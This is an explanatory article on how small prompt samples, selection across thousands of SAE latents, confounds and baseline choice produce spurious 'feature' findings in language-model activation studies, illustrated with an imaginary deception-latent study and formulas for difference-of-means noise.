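# Spurious feature findings in small-sample studies of language model activations

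## What an activation comparison is and how it can mislead

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. One of its most common methods for language models is the activation comparison. Researchers run a model on two sets of prompts, record the numbers it computes along the way, and look for differences between the sets. If one set is deceptive and the other honest, they may report a difference as a "deception feature" and then use it to build a lie detector or change the model's behaviour. The method takes little time or compute, but it easily produces false findings, especially when researchers search thousands of candidate differences using only a few dozen prompts.

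A language model processes text as tokens (words or pieces of words), which pass through a stack of layers. After each layer, every token has a list of numbers, which the next layer takes as input and adds to. An activation is one of these lists, the vector at one layer and one token position. Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta that interpretability researchers often use, has 32 layers and activations of 4,096 numbers. A prompt of 100 tokens therefore yields 3,200 activations, and researchers have to choose which to examine. They commonly use the activation at the last token before the model answers, or the average over all the prompt's tokens.

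One of those 4,096 numbers may not mean anything by itself. Most of the field works from what *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) calls the linear representation hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a model represents a concept, or feature, as a direction in the space of activations, and the further an activation lies along that direction, the more strongly the concept is present. A related idea, superposition, is that models represent more features than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost perpendicular.

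If features overlap like that, something has to pull them apart, and the usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the first one's activations. It rewrites an activation x as a sum:

x ≈ b + f₁(x)·d₁ + f₂(x)·d₂ + f₃(x)·d₃ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, each d is a fixed direction, and each f(x) is a number that is either zero or positive. Each unit of this dictionary is called a latent. Training rewards a close reconstruction with little latent activity, so almost all latents stay at zero on any given token. In the SAEs that Templeton and colleagues trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, fewer than 300 latents were active on an average token, out of a million or more. In *Llama Scope*, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) published SAEs for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B. The smaller ones have 32,768 latents, eight for each dimension of the activation. Latents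 have no labels at first, so researchers label each one by reading the texts on which it is most active.

Researchers again disagree about whether models need this untangling. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a single neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its main evidence for superposition. If they are right, future studies may compare neurons instead of latents. The statistical problem would hardly change, since a model also has many thousands of neurons.

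### From forty prompts to a headline

Imagine a study of deception, with numbers calculated from its design rather than measured. A team writes 20 prompts that lead a model to deceive (the target condition) and 20 that lead it to answer honestly (the baseline condition). It runs all 40 through a model with activations of width 4,096 and keeps one activation per prompt, from the last token at a middle layer. The team then passes these activations through an SAE with 32,768 latents and ranks the latents by how differently they fire in the two conditions. It could instead have subtracted one condition's average activation from the other's to get a single direction, called the difference of means. The top-ranked latent fires more on the deceptive prompts. In other text, it fires most strongly on passages about plots and secrets, so the team calls it the deception latent.

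In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) built directions for abstract concepts in Llama 3.1 8B from 20 examples of each concept and 20 of a contrasting one.

The team supports the name with two numbers. Cohen's d, an effect size, is the gap between the two averages divided by the typical spread (the standard deviation) within a condition. The deception latent has d = 1.4, which is large. The p-value is the probability of seeing a gap at least this big if the conditions did not differ. With 20 prompts per condition, d = 1.4 gives a p-value of about 0.00008. Researchers commonly treat anything under 0.05 as significant, so the evidence looks overwhelming.

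But that p-value holds for one latent chosen in advance, and the team looked at 32,768. Suppose that no latent differs between the conditions at all. Then 32,768 × 0.00008, or two to three latents, would still show a gap of that size, and the ranking would put them at the top. (The sum assumes values that spread in a bell shape. Real latents sit at zero most of the time and many would be silent on all 40 prompts, so the true count would be different.)

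Testing the latent on held-out prompts, which played no part in the search, would expose the problem. The prompts that produced the d of 1.4 are in-sample. If the team writes 40 new prompts and tests only this latent on them, a chance finding has a one in twenty chance of reaching p < 0.05 again, while a true gap of 1.4 would almost certainly reach it. Some studies skip this step. *Falsehood and Impossibility Are Different Directions in an AI's Representation of Language* (2026) used the same 85 prompts to pick latents out of 16,384 and to display them. It discloses this and fairly calls the latents "correlational candidates".

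It is harder to say how common such gaps are. In *The Story is Not the Science*, Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026) checked 30 interpretability projects and found that 80% failed at least one coherence check, a category that includes statistical significance and effect size. But AI agents had produced 20 of the 30 projects, so the figure is a poor guide to what human researchers publish.

### Why the samples are small

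Twenty prompts per side is more than many studies use. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, computed the direction for a word by taking the activations on one prompt, "Tell me about" followed by the word, and subtracting the average activations on the same prompt with other words. *Steering Awareness* (2025) also used a single prompt per concept for its mean differences, but used 17 templates for methods that need more than one prompt. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) used about 50 pairs per behaviour.

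There are good reasons for some of these small samples. A matched pair, two prompts alike in everything except the property of interest, takes thought to write by hand. Some behaviours are rare, or nobody can label them with confidence. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the field lacks examples that clearly count as strategic deception, because the label depends on what a model believes and intends. Many studies get round this by putting the model in a fictional scenario, but then it is unclear whether the model is deceiving anyone or just playing a part. Long responses are also slow to collect, since a coding agent may work for an hour and produce one transcript.

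A tiny sample can be enough if the prompts are very uniform. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrapped identical task texts in two framings and took the difference between the mean activations. A single task text gave nearly the same direction as the full set, with a cosine of 0.9925, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. On another group's prompts, which varied more in surface form, the same test gave 0.138. The number of prompts is therefore a poor guide to whether a sample is large enough unless one also knows how much the prompts vary.

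In many studies, however, collecting more data would take little effort. Hahami and colleagues had a language model write 20 examples for each side of their comparison from a few samples, and it could have written 2,000. Running that many short prompts through an 8-billion-parameter model takes minutes on a single graphics card. The main work is checking that the new prompts differ from one another, since language models tend to repeat themselves when asked for many examples.

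### Six sources of spurious findings

A finding of this kind combines two claims, that activations differ between the conditions and that the difference reflects the property the feature is named after. The finding is spurious if either claim is false, whether because of chance, selection, a confound or the measuring method. It is useful to distinguish six sources of spurious findings because they need different remedies.

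Sampling noise is the simplest way a comparison can mislead. Prompts vary in topic, length and tone, and these differences don't average out exactly over 20 prompts. If the team split 40 honest prompts into two random halves, the halves would differ on a typical latent by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Subtracting one group's mean from the other's always gives a direction, even if there is no systematic difference between the groups.

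Choosing the strongest result from many candidates selects the largest instance of that ordinary noise, as with the deception latent. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) makes the same point about SAEs in general, noting that testing thousands of latents against any target will produce many correlations by chance. The same selection occurs when a team tries several layers and token positions and reports the best one, even if the paper doesn't mention the others.

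Dependent samples can make a small study look like a large one. Suppose each of the 40 prompts yields a response of 500 tokens and the team counts every token as a separate sample. The team then has 20,000 activations from only 40 prompts, and p-values that treat those activations as independent can be far too small. Statisticians call this error pseudoreplication. He and colleagues note that activations from different positions in one document tend to be highly correlated, and they shuffled their training data for that reason.

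When a comparison is confounded, the difference between the conditions is real, but something other than the named property causes it. If all 20 deceptive prompts ask the model to play a character and none of the honest ones do, the deception latent may be a role-play latent. Noël found a confound in work on whether models can tell that they are being tested. The standard data for scoring directions meant to represent this awareness compares synthetic multiple-choice questions with real user requests, which also differ in format. A direction built to contain no information about testing still recovered a substantial part of each published score.

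A faulty measurement can produce a spurious effect even when the prompts match perfectly. Hahami and colleagues added concept directions to a model's activations and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. After they corrected for the model's usual preference for "no", its accuracy in the best case was 97.3%, against 50% by chance. They then repeated the injections with unrelated questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The model moved toward "yes" by almost the same amount (3.22 against 3.19, in the units of the model's output scores). The injection pushed the model toward "yes" regardless of the question, and the corrected accuracy had counted that push as detection.

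The last source is a real correlate that the model does not use. An activation may contain information about deception that no later layer uses. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, had a model complete "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Switching off the latent that a statistical ranking put first for this task barely changed the probability of "Turkish", while switching off the latent ranked 23rd raised it from 0.349 to 0.403. They picked that example after the fact, so it only illustrates the problem. They also prove that ordinary prompts, which move activations in only some directions, do not determine how the output would respond to a push in any other direction.

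When a feature correlates with deception but the model does not use it, whether the finding is spurious depends on the claim. It can be true that the activation contains information about deception. But it is false that the model uses the feature to deceive, and a finding that it does is spurious even if every number in the paper is correct.

### What more data cures

Sampling noise shrinks with the square root of the number of prompts, so using a hundred times as many prompts reduces it to a tenth. Adding prompts also solves the problem of dependence, provided they are new prompts and not just more tokens from the old ones.

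Larger samples only partly fix the selection problem. At p < 0.05, about 1,640 of 32,768 latents with no real difference will pass, whether there are 20 prompts a side or 2,000. But a latent needs a Cohen's d of about 0.64 to pass with 20 prompts a side and only about 0.06 with 2,000, so with the larger sample a reader who checks effect sizes can dismiss most of the false positives. Removing them still requires a stricter threshold or a held-out test.

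The other three sources survive any number of prompts of the same kind. More prompts make a confound worse in one respect, because the p-value falls while the feature's name stays wrong. Held-out prompts do not help either if the team writes them the same way. Noël quantified this for scores that compare models, using a reliability coefficient that runs from 0 to 1. The usual design, with one wording and one sample of test items, scored 0.018. Unlimited items would raise that only to 0.021, while unlimited wordings, which vary what the usual design holds fixed, would raise it to 0.541.

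*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-imaging experiment on a dead salmon, sorts the field's errors into four failure modes. Estimation error covers variance and missing statistical corrections. Misspecification means that even the best explanation of the permitted kind fits badly. Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations fit equally well. The fourth is a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed about it.

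| Source of the spurious finding | Effect of more prompts of the same kind | Nearest failure mode |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sampling noise | Cures it | Estimation error |
| Selection | Shrinks the false effects but not their number | Estimation error |
| Dependent samples | Cures it, if the prompts are independent | Estimation error |
| Confound | Makes the wrong name look more certain | Non-identifiability, or mismatch |
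| Faulty method | None | Mismatch |
| Correlate the model does not use | None | Mismatch |

The confound row is debatable. If every deceptive prompt is also a role-play prompt, "deception" and "role-play" explain the 40 activations equally well, which looks like non-identifiability. *The Dead Salmons* uses that term more broadly, for a question that no amount of the permitted evidence can settle, and warns that better uncertainty estimates do not by themselves resolve it. Misspecification has no row because it mostly hides features. For example, a search for a single latent may well miss a concept that the model spreads over several directions.

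## Difference of means and its sampling error

Instead of ranking latents, the team in the imaginary deception study could have used the difference of means. If a₁ … aₙ are the activations in the target condition and b₁ … bₙ those in the baseline condition, this difference is

δ = (a₁ + … + aₙ)/n − (b₁ + … + bₙ)/n

The difference of means, δ, is a vector of 4,096 numbers. Researchers can take its dot product with a new activation to score how far the activation lies along δ, and treat a high score as a sign of deception. They can also add δ to the activations while the model generates text, to push the output toward the target behaviour. This is called steering, and much of the literature calls δ a steering vector.

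The method is still a common default. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) adopts it as the "simpler and well-supported" option and notes that steering with SAEs has shown no clear advantage in comparable settings. The paper describes two versions that differ mainly in n. Activation addition uses the difference in activations between a single pair of prompts. Contrastive activation addition averages the differences within many pairs, which gives the same vector as subtracting the two means, however the prompts are paired.

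### Means, principal components and probes

Two other methods also reduce a contrast to one direction. One uses the first principal component of the paired differences, which is the direction along which those differences vary most. The other trains a linear probe, a classifier that scores activations using a vector of weights, to separate target from baseline activations, and uses the weights as the direction. These two methods and the difference of means can give quite different directions on the same prompts.

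Im and Li (2025), in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, argue for the mean difference, starting from an idealised case in which every target activation equals its baseline partner plus one fixed vector v*. Averaging the differences then returns v* exactly. The first principal component of the differences is undefined because identical differences have no variance. A probe initialised at zero takes its first training step in a direction close to the mean difference, but later steps can move it away, especially with few samples, and the length of the probe's vector need not match that of v*.

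They then prove that, among all fixed vectors v, the mean difference minimises the average of |a − b − v|², the squared distance between a target activation a and its baseline partner b after b is shifted by v. This follows because the mean of any set of vectors is the point with the smallest average squared distance to them.

Im and Li also compared the methods on seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model. On held-out multiple-choice questions, the mean difference gave the highest average probability of the desired answer for all seven. For corrigibility (accepting correction from humans), it reached 86%, against 79% for the probe and 64% for the principal component. The probe did better on three of the seven behaviours when the model wrote free text. On questions where the unsteered model already favoured the desired answer, adding the probe's vector raised that answer's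 probability, while adding the mean difference lowered it for every behaviour.

This is decent evidence about steering, but weaker evidence about whether a feature is real. The case against principal components depends on a convention, since an analyst who doesn't centre the differences first, or who randomly swaps the order within pairs, would recover v* up to its sign. More importantly, the theorem holds for any data with finite means, so even if the two conditions do not differ, the difference in means between 20 deceptive and 20 honest prompts is still the best fixed shift between those particular prompts.

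The mean difference has one advantage over a probe in small samples. A linear classifier can perfectly separate 40 points in 4,096 dimensions under any labelling, barring coincidences such as duplicate points, so a probe's perfect score on its own training prompts is not evidence that it has found a real feature. The same problem can affect much larger samples. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, fitted two kinds of linear classifier to 500 positive and 500 negative activations from Llama 2 7B, which also have 4,096 dimensions. The two groups separated almost completely when projected onto the classifiers' directions, even for behaviours that steering barely affected. Such separation was close to guaranteed with 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions. The same groups overlapped heavily when projected onto the difference of means.

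### How long the difference is when there is no effect

Suppose the deceptive and honest prompts produce activations from the same distribution, so that the true difference is zero. Take one of the 4,096 numbers and call its variance σ². The average of n independent prompts has variance σ²/n, and the difference between two such averages has variance 2σ²/n. Since the true difference is zero, this is also the expected square of that number in δ. Adding up all 4,096 numbers gives the expected squared length:

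E|δ|² = 2·tr(Σ)/n

Here Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations within a condition, and its trace, tr(Σ), is the sum of the 4,096 variances. The formula holds for independent prompts and finite variances, even if the activations are not normally distributed. The average squared distance between two activations from the same condition is 2·tr(Σ), so with 20 prompts per condition, the difference between the means of two identical conditions is typically about 22% as long as the distance between two individual activations.

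If the true difference is μ, the measured difference δ has expected squared length E|δ|² = |μ|² + 2·tr(Σ)/n. The second term comes from sampling noise, so δ is too long on average and gets shorter as the sample grows. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that the raw difference between positive and negative examples shrank with more examples, while steering with it improved. The paper took this as a sign that stability matters more than length. The formula explains this result, because part of the length of a small-sample vector is noise, so a long difference vector is not by itself a sign of a strong feature.

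Statisticians know the problem from other fields. *Significance Analysis of High-Dimensional, Low-Sample Size Partially Labeled Data* (2015) warns that when data have far more dimensions than samples, the distance between two classes mainly reflects error summed over the dimensions rather than the true difference in means.

Matched pairs can reduce the noise. If both prompts in a pair have the same topic and length, the effect of topic and length on the activations largely cancels in the subtraction. The noise term becomes the total variance of the pair differences divided by n, which can be far below 2·tr(Σ)/n. This is probably why Noël, who used identical task texts in two framings, needed only one text to get a stable direction.

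### How well noise separates the prompts it came from

The team would more likely report how well δ separates the two conditions than the length of δ. It would score all 40 prompts along δ and compute Cohen's d (the gap between the two conditions' mean scores, in standard deviations). Cohen's d can be very large even with no true effect.

The gap along δ is simply the length of δ, so its expected square is 2·tr(Σ)/n. The spread takes one more step. Activations vary more in some directions than in others. Let λ₁, λ₂, … be the variances along the principal components of Σ, which add up to tr(Σ). The noise in δ has an expected squared component of 2λᵢ/n along the i-th of these directions, so it leans toward the directions in which the activations vary most. The variance of the scores along δ is then roughly an average of the λs in which each λ counts in proportion to its own size, or Σλ²/Σλ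 (from here on, Σ in front of λ means a sum). Dividing the squared gap by this variance gives

(2·Σλ/n) ÷ (Σλ²/Σλ) = (2/n) · (Σλ)²/Σλ² = 2D/n

where D = (Σλ)²/Σλ² is the participation ratio. It estimates how many dimensions the activations effectively vary in. If they vary equally in 50 directions and not at all in the rest, D is 50. If one direction holds nearly all the variance, D is close to 1. The apparent separation is the square root of the result, about √(2D/n) standard deviations.

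A direction fixed in advance would show a chance gap of about √(2/n) standard deviations between two groups of n prompts, or about 0.3 when n is 20. The chance gap along the difference of means is √D times as large because this direction combines the chance gaps in all D effective dimensions, each with the sign that increases the separation.

For n = 20, the formula gives these values (the accuracies assume bell-shaped scores and a threshold halfway between the two averages):

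| Participation ratio D | Apparent separation | In-sample accuracy | Expected held-out separation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4,096 | 20 | 100% | 0 |
| 97 | 3.1 | 94% | 0 |
| 40 | 2.0 | 84% | 0 |
| 27 | 1.6 | 79% | 0 |
| 15 | 1.2 | 73% | 0 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 69% | 0 |

The held-out column is zero because the scores of new prompts differ between the conditions only by ordinary chance, in either direction.

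*Measure of Strength of Evidence for Visually Observed Differences between Subpopulations* (2021) illustrates the effect by shuffling the class labels, computing the difference of means between the shuffled groups and plotting the data along it. In one example, the shuffled groups separated well, while the real classes were mixed together. A fair test therefore has to recompute the direction after every shuffle, as *Direction-Projection-Permutation for High Dimensional Hypothesis Tests* (2013) proposes. Keeping the original direction would leave out the step that creates the separation.

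### Which participation ratio is realistic

The size of the problem thus depends on D, and for language models D is far below the width of the activation. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) measured D in four open models while studying how they come to refuse requests. D ranged from about 9 to 15 at the decision token, the last marker in the prompt before the model starts its answer. Three of the models also had measurements on the text of the request itself, where D ranged from 27 to 97, depending on the model and on whether the activation came from the request's last token or from an average over its tokens.

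The imaginary team used the last token before the answer, where noise alone would give an apparent separation of about 1 standard deviation and an in-sample accuracy of around 70%. A team that averaged over the prompt's tokens, or took the last word of the request, could see a separation of 1.6 to 3.1 standard deviations from noise alone. In Llama 3.1 8B, moving from the decision token to the last token of the request raised D from 10 to 97. D would reach 4,096, and the separation 20, only if activations varied equally and independently in every dimension, and no D measured here is close to that.

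These low figures may understate the sampling error in other studies. The texts all came from one research programme on refusal and moral judgment, and more varied prompts could well have a higher D. The formula also needs the variation within one condition, while Reblitz-Richardson computed D over each model's whole set of texts. D also depends on preprocessing. In one set of measurements, it was 1.0 for Qwen2.5 7B and 1.5 for Llama 3.1 8B, because one coordinate of the activation accounted for almost all the variance. Rescaling every coordinate to the same variance, a routine step, raised the two values to 39 and 89. With 20 prompts per condition, the separation expected from noise would rise from under 0.4 in both models to 2 in Qwen and 3 in Llama.

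The team also can't safely measure D on its own 40 prompts. As Reblitz-Richardson points out, n samples vary in at most n − 1 dimensions, so the estimate can't exceed that, whatever the true value. In *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) show that the usual estimate is highly biased in small samples and offer a corrected one, which they tested on brain recordings and a large language model. For bell-shaped data, a true D of 40 would come out at about 19 in the imaginary study. The team would then expect noise to give a separation of 1.4 when the real figure is 2. The same bias affects the higher published values. With 240 texts per model, an estimate of 97 suggests a true D of around 160, while estimates near 10 barely change when corrected.

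A low effective dimension D also makes unrelated directions look alike. The cosine between two differences of means that are pure independent noise typically has a magnitude of about 1/√D. If the noise had equal variance in all 4,096 dimensions, this would be 0.016, and a cosine of 0.3 between a "deception direction" and a "guilt direction" would be remarkable. At a decision token with D = 10, noise alone typically produces a cosine of about 0.3 in magnitude.

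### How close the estimate comes to a real direction

When the conditions do differ, the measured δ is the true difference μ plus noise. The noise is nearly perpendicular to μ if the activations vary in many dimensions, so the expected cosine between the estimated and the true direction is about

|μ| / √(|μ|² + 2·tr(Σ)/n)

The formula is easier to use in units of standard deviations. Let s be the true separation between the conditions in these units, and assume that the activations vary about as much along the true direction as along a typical noise direction. The cosine is then s/√(s² + 2D/n). For a true separation of 2 standard deviations and 20 prompts per condition, it is 0.89 if D is 10, 0.71 if D is 40 and 0.10 if D is 4,096.

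Noise inflates the in-sample result here as well. With D = 40, the team would measure a separation of about 2.8 on its own prompts, although the true separation is 2. The feature is real, but the measured direction points partly the wrong way, so it would separate the conditions by only 1.4 on new prompts, half the reported effect.

In all these formulas the squared noise falls as 1/n. Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, prove a version of this for concept vectors, which are closely related and contrast examples of a concept, such as striped objects, with random examples. They show that the difference of means has total variance tr(Σ)/N, where Σ is the covariance of the random examples and N is their number. Directions from logistic regression have the same 1/N rate when N is large and some technical conditions hold. In experiments with images,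 tables and text, including a 1.7-billion-parameter language model, the variance roughly followed the predicted curve, usually most closely for the difference of means.

The theorem treats the concept examples as fixed, so it has one term where the formula for δ has two. This suits studies in which concept examples are scarce and random ones are easy to get, but it leaves out the uncertainty from the concept examples. If the imaginary team kept its 20 deceptive prompts and added honest prompts without limit, the squared noise would fall by at most half, and the length of the noise by at most 29%. The noise from the baseline prompts also enters every other contrast that uses them, which matters when a study compares several features. When Wenkmann and Garreau varied the number of concept examples in separate experiments, the directions generally became more stable as that number grew.

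They also found that a more stable concept vector makes later results more stable only up to a point. One common score is the share of inputs for which a small push along the vector would raise the model's confidence in a class. In most of their settings, the variance of this score levelled off as N grew. They attribute this to inputs for which the push has an effect so close to zero that a tiny change in the vector's direction flips its sign. For this score, they recommend averaging several runs with modest samples.

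### How many pairs until the direction settles

Braun tested how many prompt pairs are needed for a stable difference of means in a language model. The data were 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's behaviour and personality. Each pair was one question with two answers appended, one that matched the behaviour and one that did not. Braun recorded the activations of Llama 2 7B Chat at the answer token in layer 13 and used the average difference over 500 pairs as the reference. Braun then drew random subsets of 15 to 150 pairs, 25 times for each size, and computed the cosine between each subset's direction and the reference. For most of the 36 sets, the cosine was above 0.9 with 100 pairs and above 0.95 with 150. Braun concludes that about 150 pairs are enough for a stable direction.

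This comparison overstates agreement because the subsets are part of the reference. If the pair differences were pure noise with no shared direction, the expected cosine between the average of a subset of k pairs and the average of all 500 would still be √(k/500), which is 0.45 at 100 pairs and 0.55 at 150. Readers who assume that no effect would give a cosine of zero will therefore overrate a curve that climbs to 0.5.

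Braun's results are well above that line, and a rough correction changes them little. If each pair difference is a shared vector plus independent noise, the expected cosine with the reference is √((1 + r/500)/(1 + r/k)), where r is the squared length of one pair's noise divided by that of the shared vector. A cosine of 0.9 at k = 100 pairs implies an r of about 31, which gives a cosine of 0.87 with the true shared direction. Braun's interpretation therefore holds for these data, at least for the sets that reached the thresholds.

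By the same calculation, with r = 31, a direction estimated from only 20 pairs would have a cosine of about 0.63 with the true one. Braun reports from experience that directions from 5 to 30 samples varied so widely that the variation hid real differences between prompt designs. With several hundred samples, the variation almost vanished. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025) repeats the point about small samples.

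On other data, the difference of means can stabilize with fewer examples. *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says?* (2026) reports that 50 examples were enough in five models and that going to 100 lowered the signal-to-noise ratio in every configuration. Drawing more examples from the same distribution should not lower the ratio. The paper suggests that the larger samples included more borderline questions, where the contrast between correct and incorrect answers was less clear. If so, the extra examples changed the contrast as well as the noise. The number of examples needed depends on how much the difference varies from pair to pair, so neither 50 nor 150 is a general rule.

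### Agreement among pairs and success at steering

That disagreement also mattered for steering. Tan, Chanin and colleagues had reported in 2024 that steering vectors worked well for some behaviours and poorly for others. To find out why, Braun measured the cosine between each of the 250 pair differences used to compute each vector and their average. Behaviours whose differences agreed more in direction were easier to steer on 500 separate test prompts, and fewer of those prompts moved the wrong way. Across all behaviours, about a third of the test prompts moved the wrong way, with a range from 3% to 50%. Greater separation along the difference of means also predicted successful steering.

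Braun measured both predictors on the same prompts used to compute the vector, so each has a chance level above zero. For agreement, each pair is compared with an average that includes it, and pure noise therefore gives a cosine of about 1/√n. This is only 0.06 for Braun's 250 pairs but 0.22 for 20 pairs. An average agreement of 0.25 in a study with 20 pairs is barely above chance.

The vector lengths support the same conclusion as the cosines. For the behaviours that were easiest to steer, a typical pair difference was about twice as long as the average difference, and for the hardest it was more than four times as long. In 500 pairs of pure noise, the ratio would be about 22. Even the behaviours that were hard to steer therefore had a consistent difference between matching and non-matching answers, so the failures were not caused by a sample too small to find a direction. Braun attributes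 them to a single fixed shift being a poor approximation of how the model represents these behaviours, but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational.

A consistent difference may still depend on how the researcher words the contrast. Braun built vectors for the same behaviours from seven prompt designs, which added instructions or worked examples or left out the final answer. The vectors performed about equally well on average, but the cosines between designs ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. This is partly because some designs record the activation at the answer and others just before it, but the cosine was as low as 0.25 even between designs that recorded at the same position. Sampling noise can't explain much of this with 250 pairs per vector. Some of the designs with instructions needed the fewest pairs to converge. For most behaviours, subsets of only 10 pairs already gave a cosine above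 0.95 with the full-data direction. An instruction to show or avoid a behaviour probably changes the activations in much the same way whatever question follows it, so there is little noise to average out, and the resulting direction includes everything else the instruction changed.

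## Choosing the baseline condition

A direction computed from a contrast captures everything that differs between the target and baseline conditions and nothing they share, so the baseline limits what the feature can mean. Suppose a team has 20 deceptive prompts. If the baseline prompts lead the model to answer the same questions honestly, the direction may well represent deception. If the baseline is 20 encyclopedia passages, the direction also reflects question answering, first-person speech and anything else the passages lack.

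*AutoLexSteer* (2026), which automatically constructs contrasts for steering a model from one word to another, lists length, syntax, shared words, answer format and task framing as things that often differ unintentionally along with the concept. Researchers also don't always specify what kind of baseline they mean. *EasySteer* (2025), a software toolkit for steering, describes its negative examples as "either opposite to or independent of the target concept", although these two kinds of example can give quite different directions.

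### Opposite and neutral baselines

Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces*, have a name for each case. A bipolar contrast compares the target with its opposite, and a unipolar contrast compares it with texts that lack the property:

δ_bi = μ₊ − μ₋

δ_uni = μ₊ − μ₀

Here μ₊, μ₋ and μ₀ are the mean activations on the target, opposite and neutral texts, respectively. For positive sentiment, the baseline could be harsh reviews (bipolar) or plain statements of fact (unipolar).

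Suppose, as an idealised case, that praise and criticism both add a vector e to the activation because both express an opinion, while praise also adds v and criticism subtracts it. Then μ₊ = μ₀ + e + v and μ₋ = μ₀ + e − v, so δ_bi = μ₊ − μ₋ = 2v and δ_uni = μ₊ − μ₀ = e + v. The unipolar direction therefore mixes positivity with expressing an opinion. If e is longer than v and perpendicular to it, harsh reviews score higher than neutral text on this "positivity" direction.

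A contrast between two opposed conditions, such as honest and deceptive prompts, removes whatever they share, but it can't show which condition the difference comes from. If the honest prompts all tell the model to be truthful and the deceptive prompts contain no comparable instruction, the "deception direction" may only reflect the missing instruction. A third, neutral condition without the instruction would reveal this, because the honest prompts would differ from the neutral ones along that direction and the deceptive prompts would not.

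Matched pairs can use either kind of baseline. Researchers who study many concepts at once often subtract an average over many unrelated items instead. In the deception study, the options might look like this:

| Baseline | Example | What else the direction may contain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opposite pole | Prompts that lead to honest answers | Anything peculiar to the honest prompts, such as an instruction to be truthful |
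| Neutral reference | Requests for recipes or directions | Conflict, persuasion and high stakes, which honest answers can also involve |
| Matched pairs | The same scenario with and without a reason to lie | The reason to lie, whether or not the model lies |
| Average of unrelated items | Prompts on 100 assorted subjects | Everything that sets the deceptive prompts apart from average text |

### One target against three baselines

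Triantafyllopoulos and colleagues measured how much the choice of baseline matters. They wrote sentences on 24 topics for each of three concepts, with one version per condition. For the film topic, the positive sentence was "I found the film wonderfully engaging". In the baseline versions, the speaker called the film painfully dull, mentioned watching it in the evening, or reported no strong feelings about it.

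They computed the difference of means from some of the topics and checked it against the difference in topics they had left out. Their measure is the share of the left-out difference's squared length that lies along the computed direction. It equals the squared cosine between the two, so 100% means that they point the same way or exactly opposite ways. Llama 3.1 8B gave these results:

| Target | Opposite baseline | Descriptive or ordinary baseline | Baseline that states indifference, indecision or absence |
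| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Positive sentiment | 24% | 53% | 88% |
| Left-leaning policy | 14% | 62% | 58% |
| Depression symptoms | 23% | 35% | 80% |

The example sentences suggest that it would be a mistake to choose the baseline that gives the most consistent direction across topics. For depression, the target sentence is "My usual hobbies have lost all their appeal", and the sentence stating its absence is "My usual hobbies have not lost their ordinary appeal". The difference that recurs across topics is probably the word "not", so the consistent direction may mostly represent negation. In the policy sentences, the left-leaning speaker favours something, while the neutral version reports that the public is discussing different proposals. The recurring difference there is probably that the speaker takes a side, which right-leaning speakers also do. With right-leaning sentences as the baseline,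 taking a side cancels out, and the remaining difference varies so much between policies that a direction from other topics captures only 14% of it.

The paper does not test this explanation, and its samples are small. For sentiment, each left-out difference seems to come from a single pair of sentences, so values far below 100% are to be expected. Even so, the 95% interval for depression against its opposite pole, flourishing, is 8% to 55%, which is entirely below the interval for stated absence, which starts at 63%. Stated absence also gave the highest value for depression in all five models tested, and the opposite pole gave the lowest for policy in all five. For sentiment, OLMo was the exception to the pattern.

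In another experiment that fits the idealised case above, they added each direction to activations at equal strength and measured the effect on a classifier trained to tell the target from its opposite. The bipolar direction moved the classifier's standardised score by 0.294 on average across models and concepts, while the unipolar direction moved it by 0.055. The comparison favours the bipolar direction because the classifier learned the same contrast, but it does show that most of a unipolar direction's length can lie in something other than the difference between the poles.

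### Concept vectors from a single word

Research on introspection, which asks whether models can report on their own internal states, mostly uses an average over unrelated items as the baseline. Lindsey's baseline for single-prompt vectors, such as the one from "Tell me about bread", was the mean over 100 other words. The list has 99 distinct words, because "butterflies" appears twice, and most are plural nouns such as desks, gondolas and estuaries, with a few abstract ones such as justice. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) used the same method for 500 concepts, and Hahami and colleagues used it with 50 baseline words for their concrete nouns. Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, 2026) used 99 baseline words and recorded the activations at the word itself, in the prompt "Here is a word:". They pooled these vectors with random directions.

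In *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One*, Wybitul, Rando and colleagues (2026) subtract the mean over many words because activations are not centred at zero, and a component shared by all words would dominate the cosine between any two activations. Subtracting the mean removes most of this component. They use a fixed template to avoid artefacts from handwritten pairs, such as a sentence about talking about weddings and one about not talking about them. The wording around the concept is identical in every prompt, so it largely cancels.

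The target, however, is still a single prompt. With n target prompts and m baseline prompts that vary equally, the expected squared length of the noise in the difference is

tr(Σ)·(1/n + 1/m)

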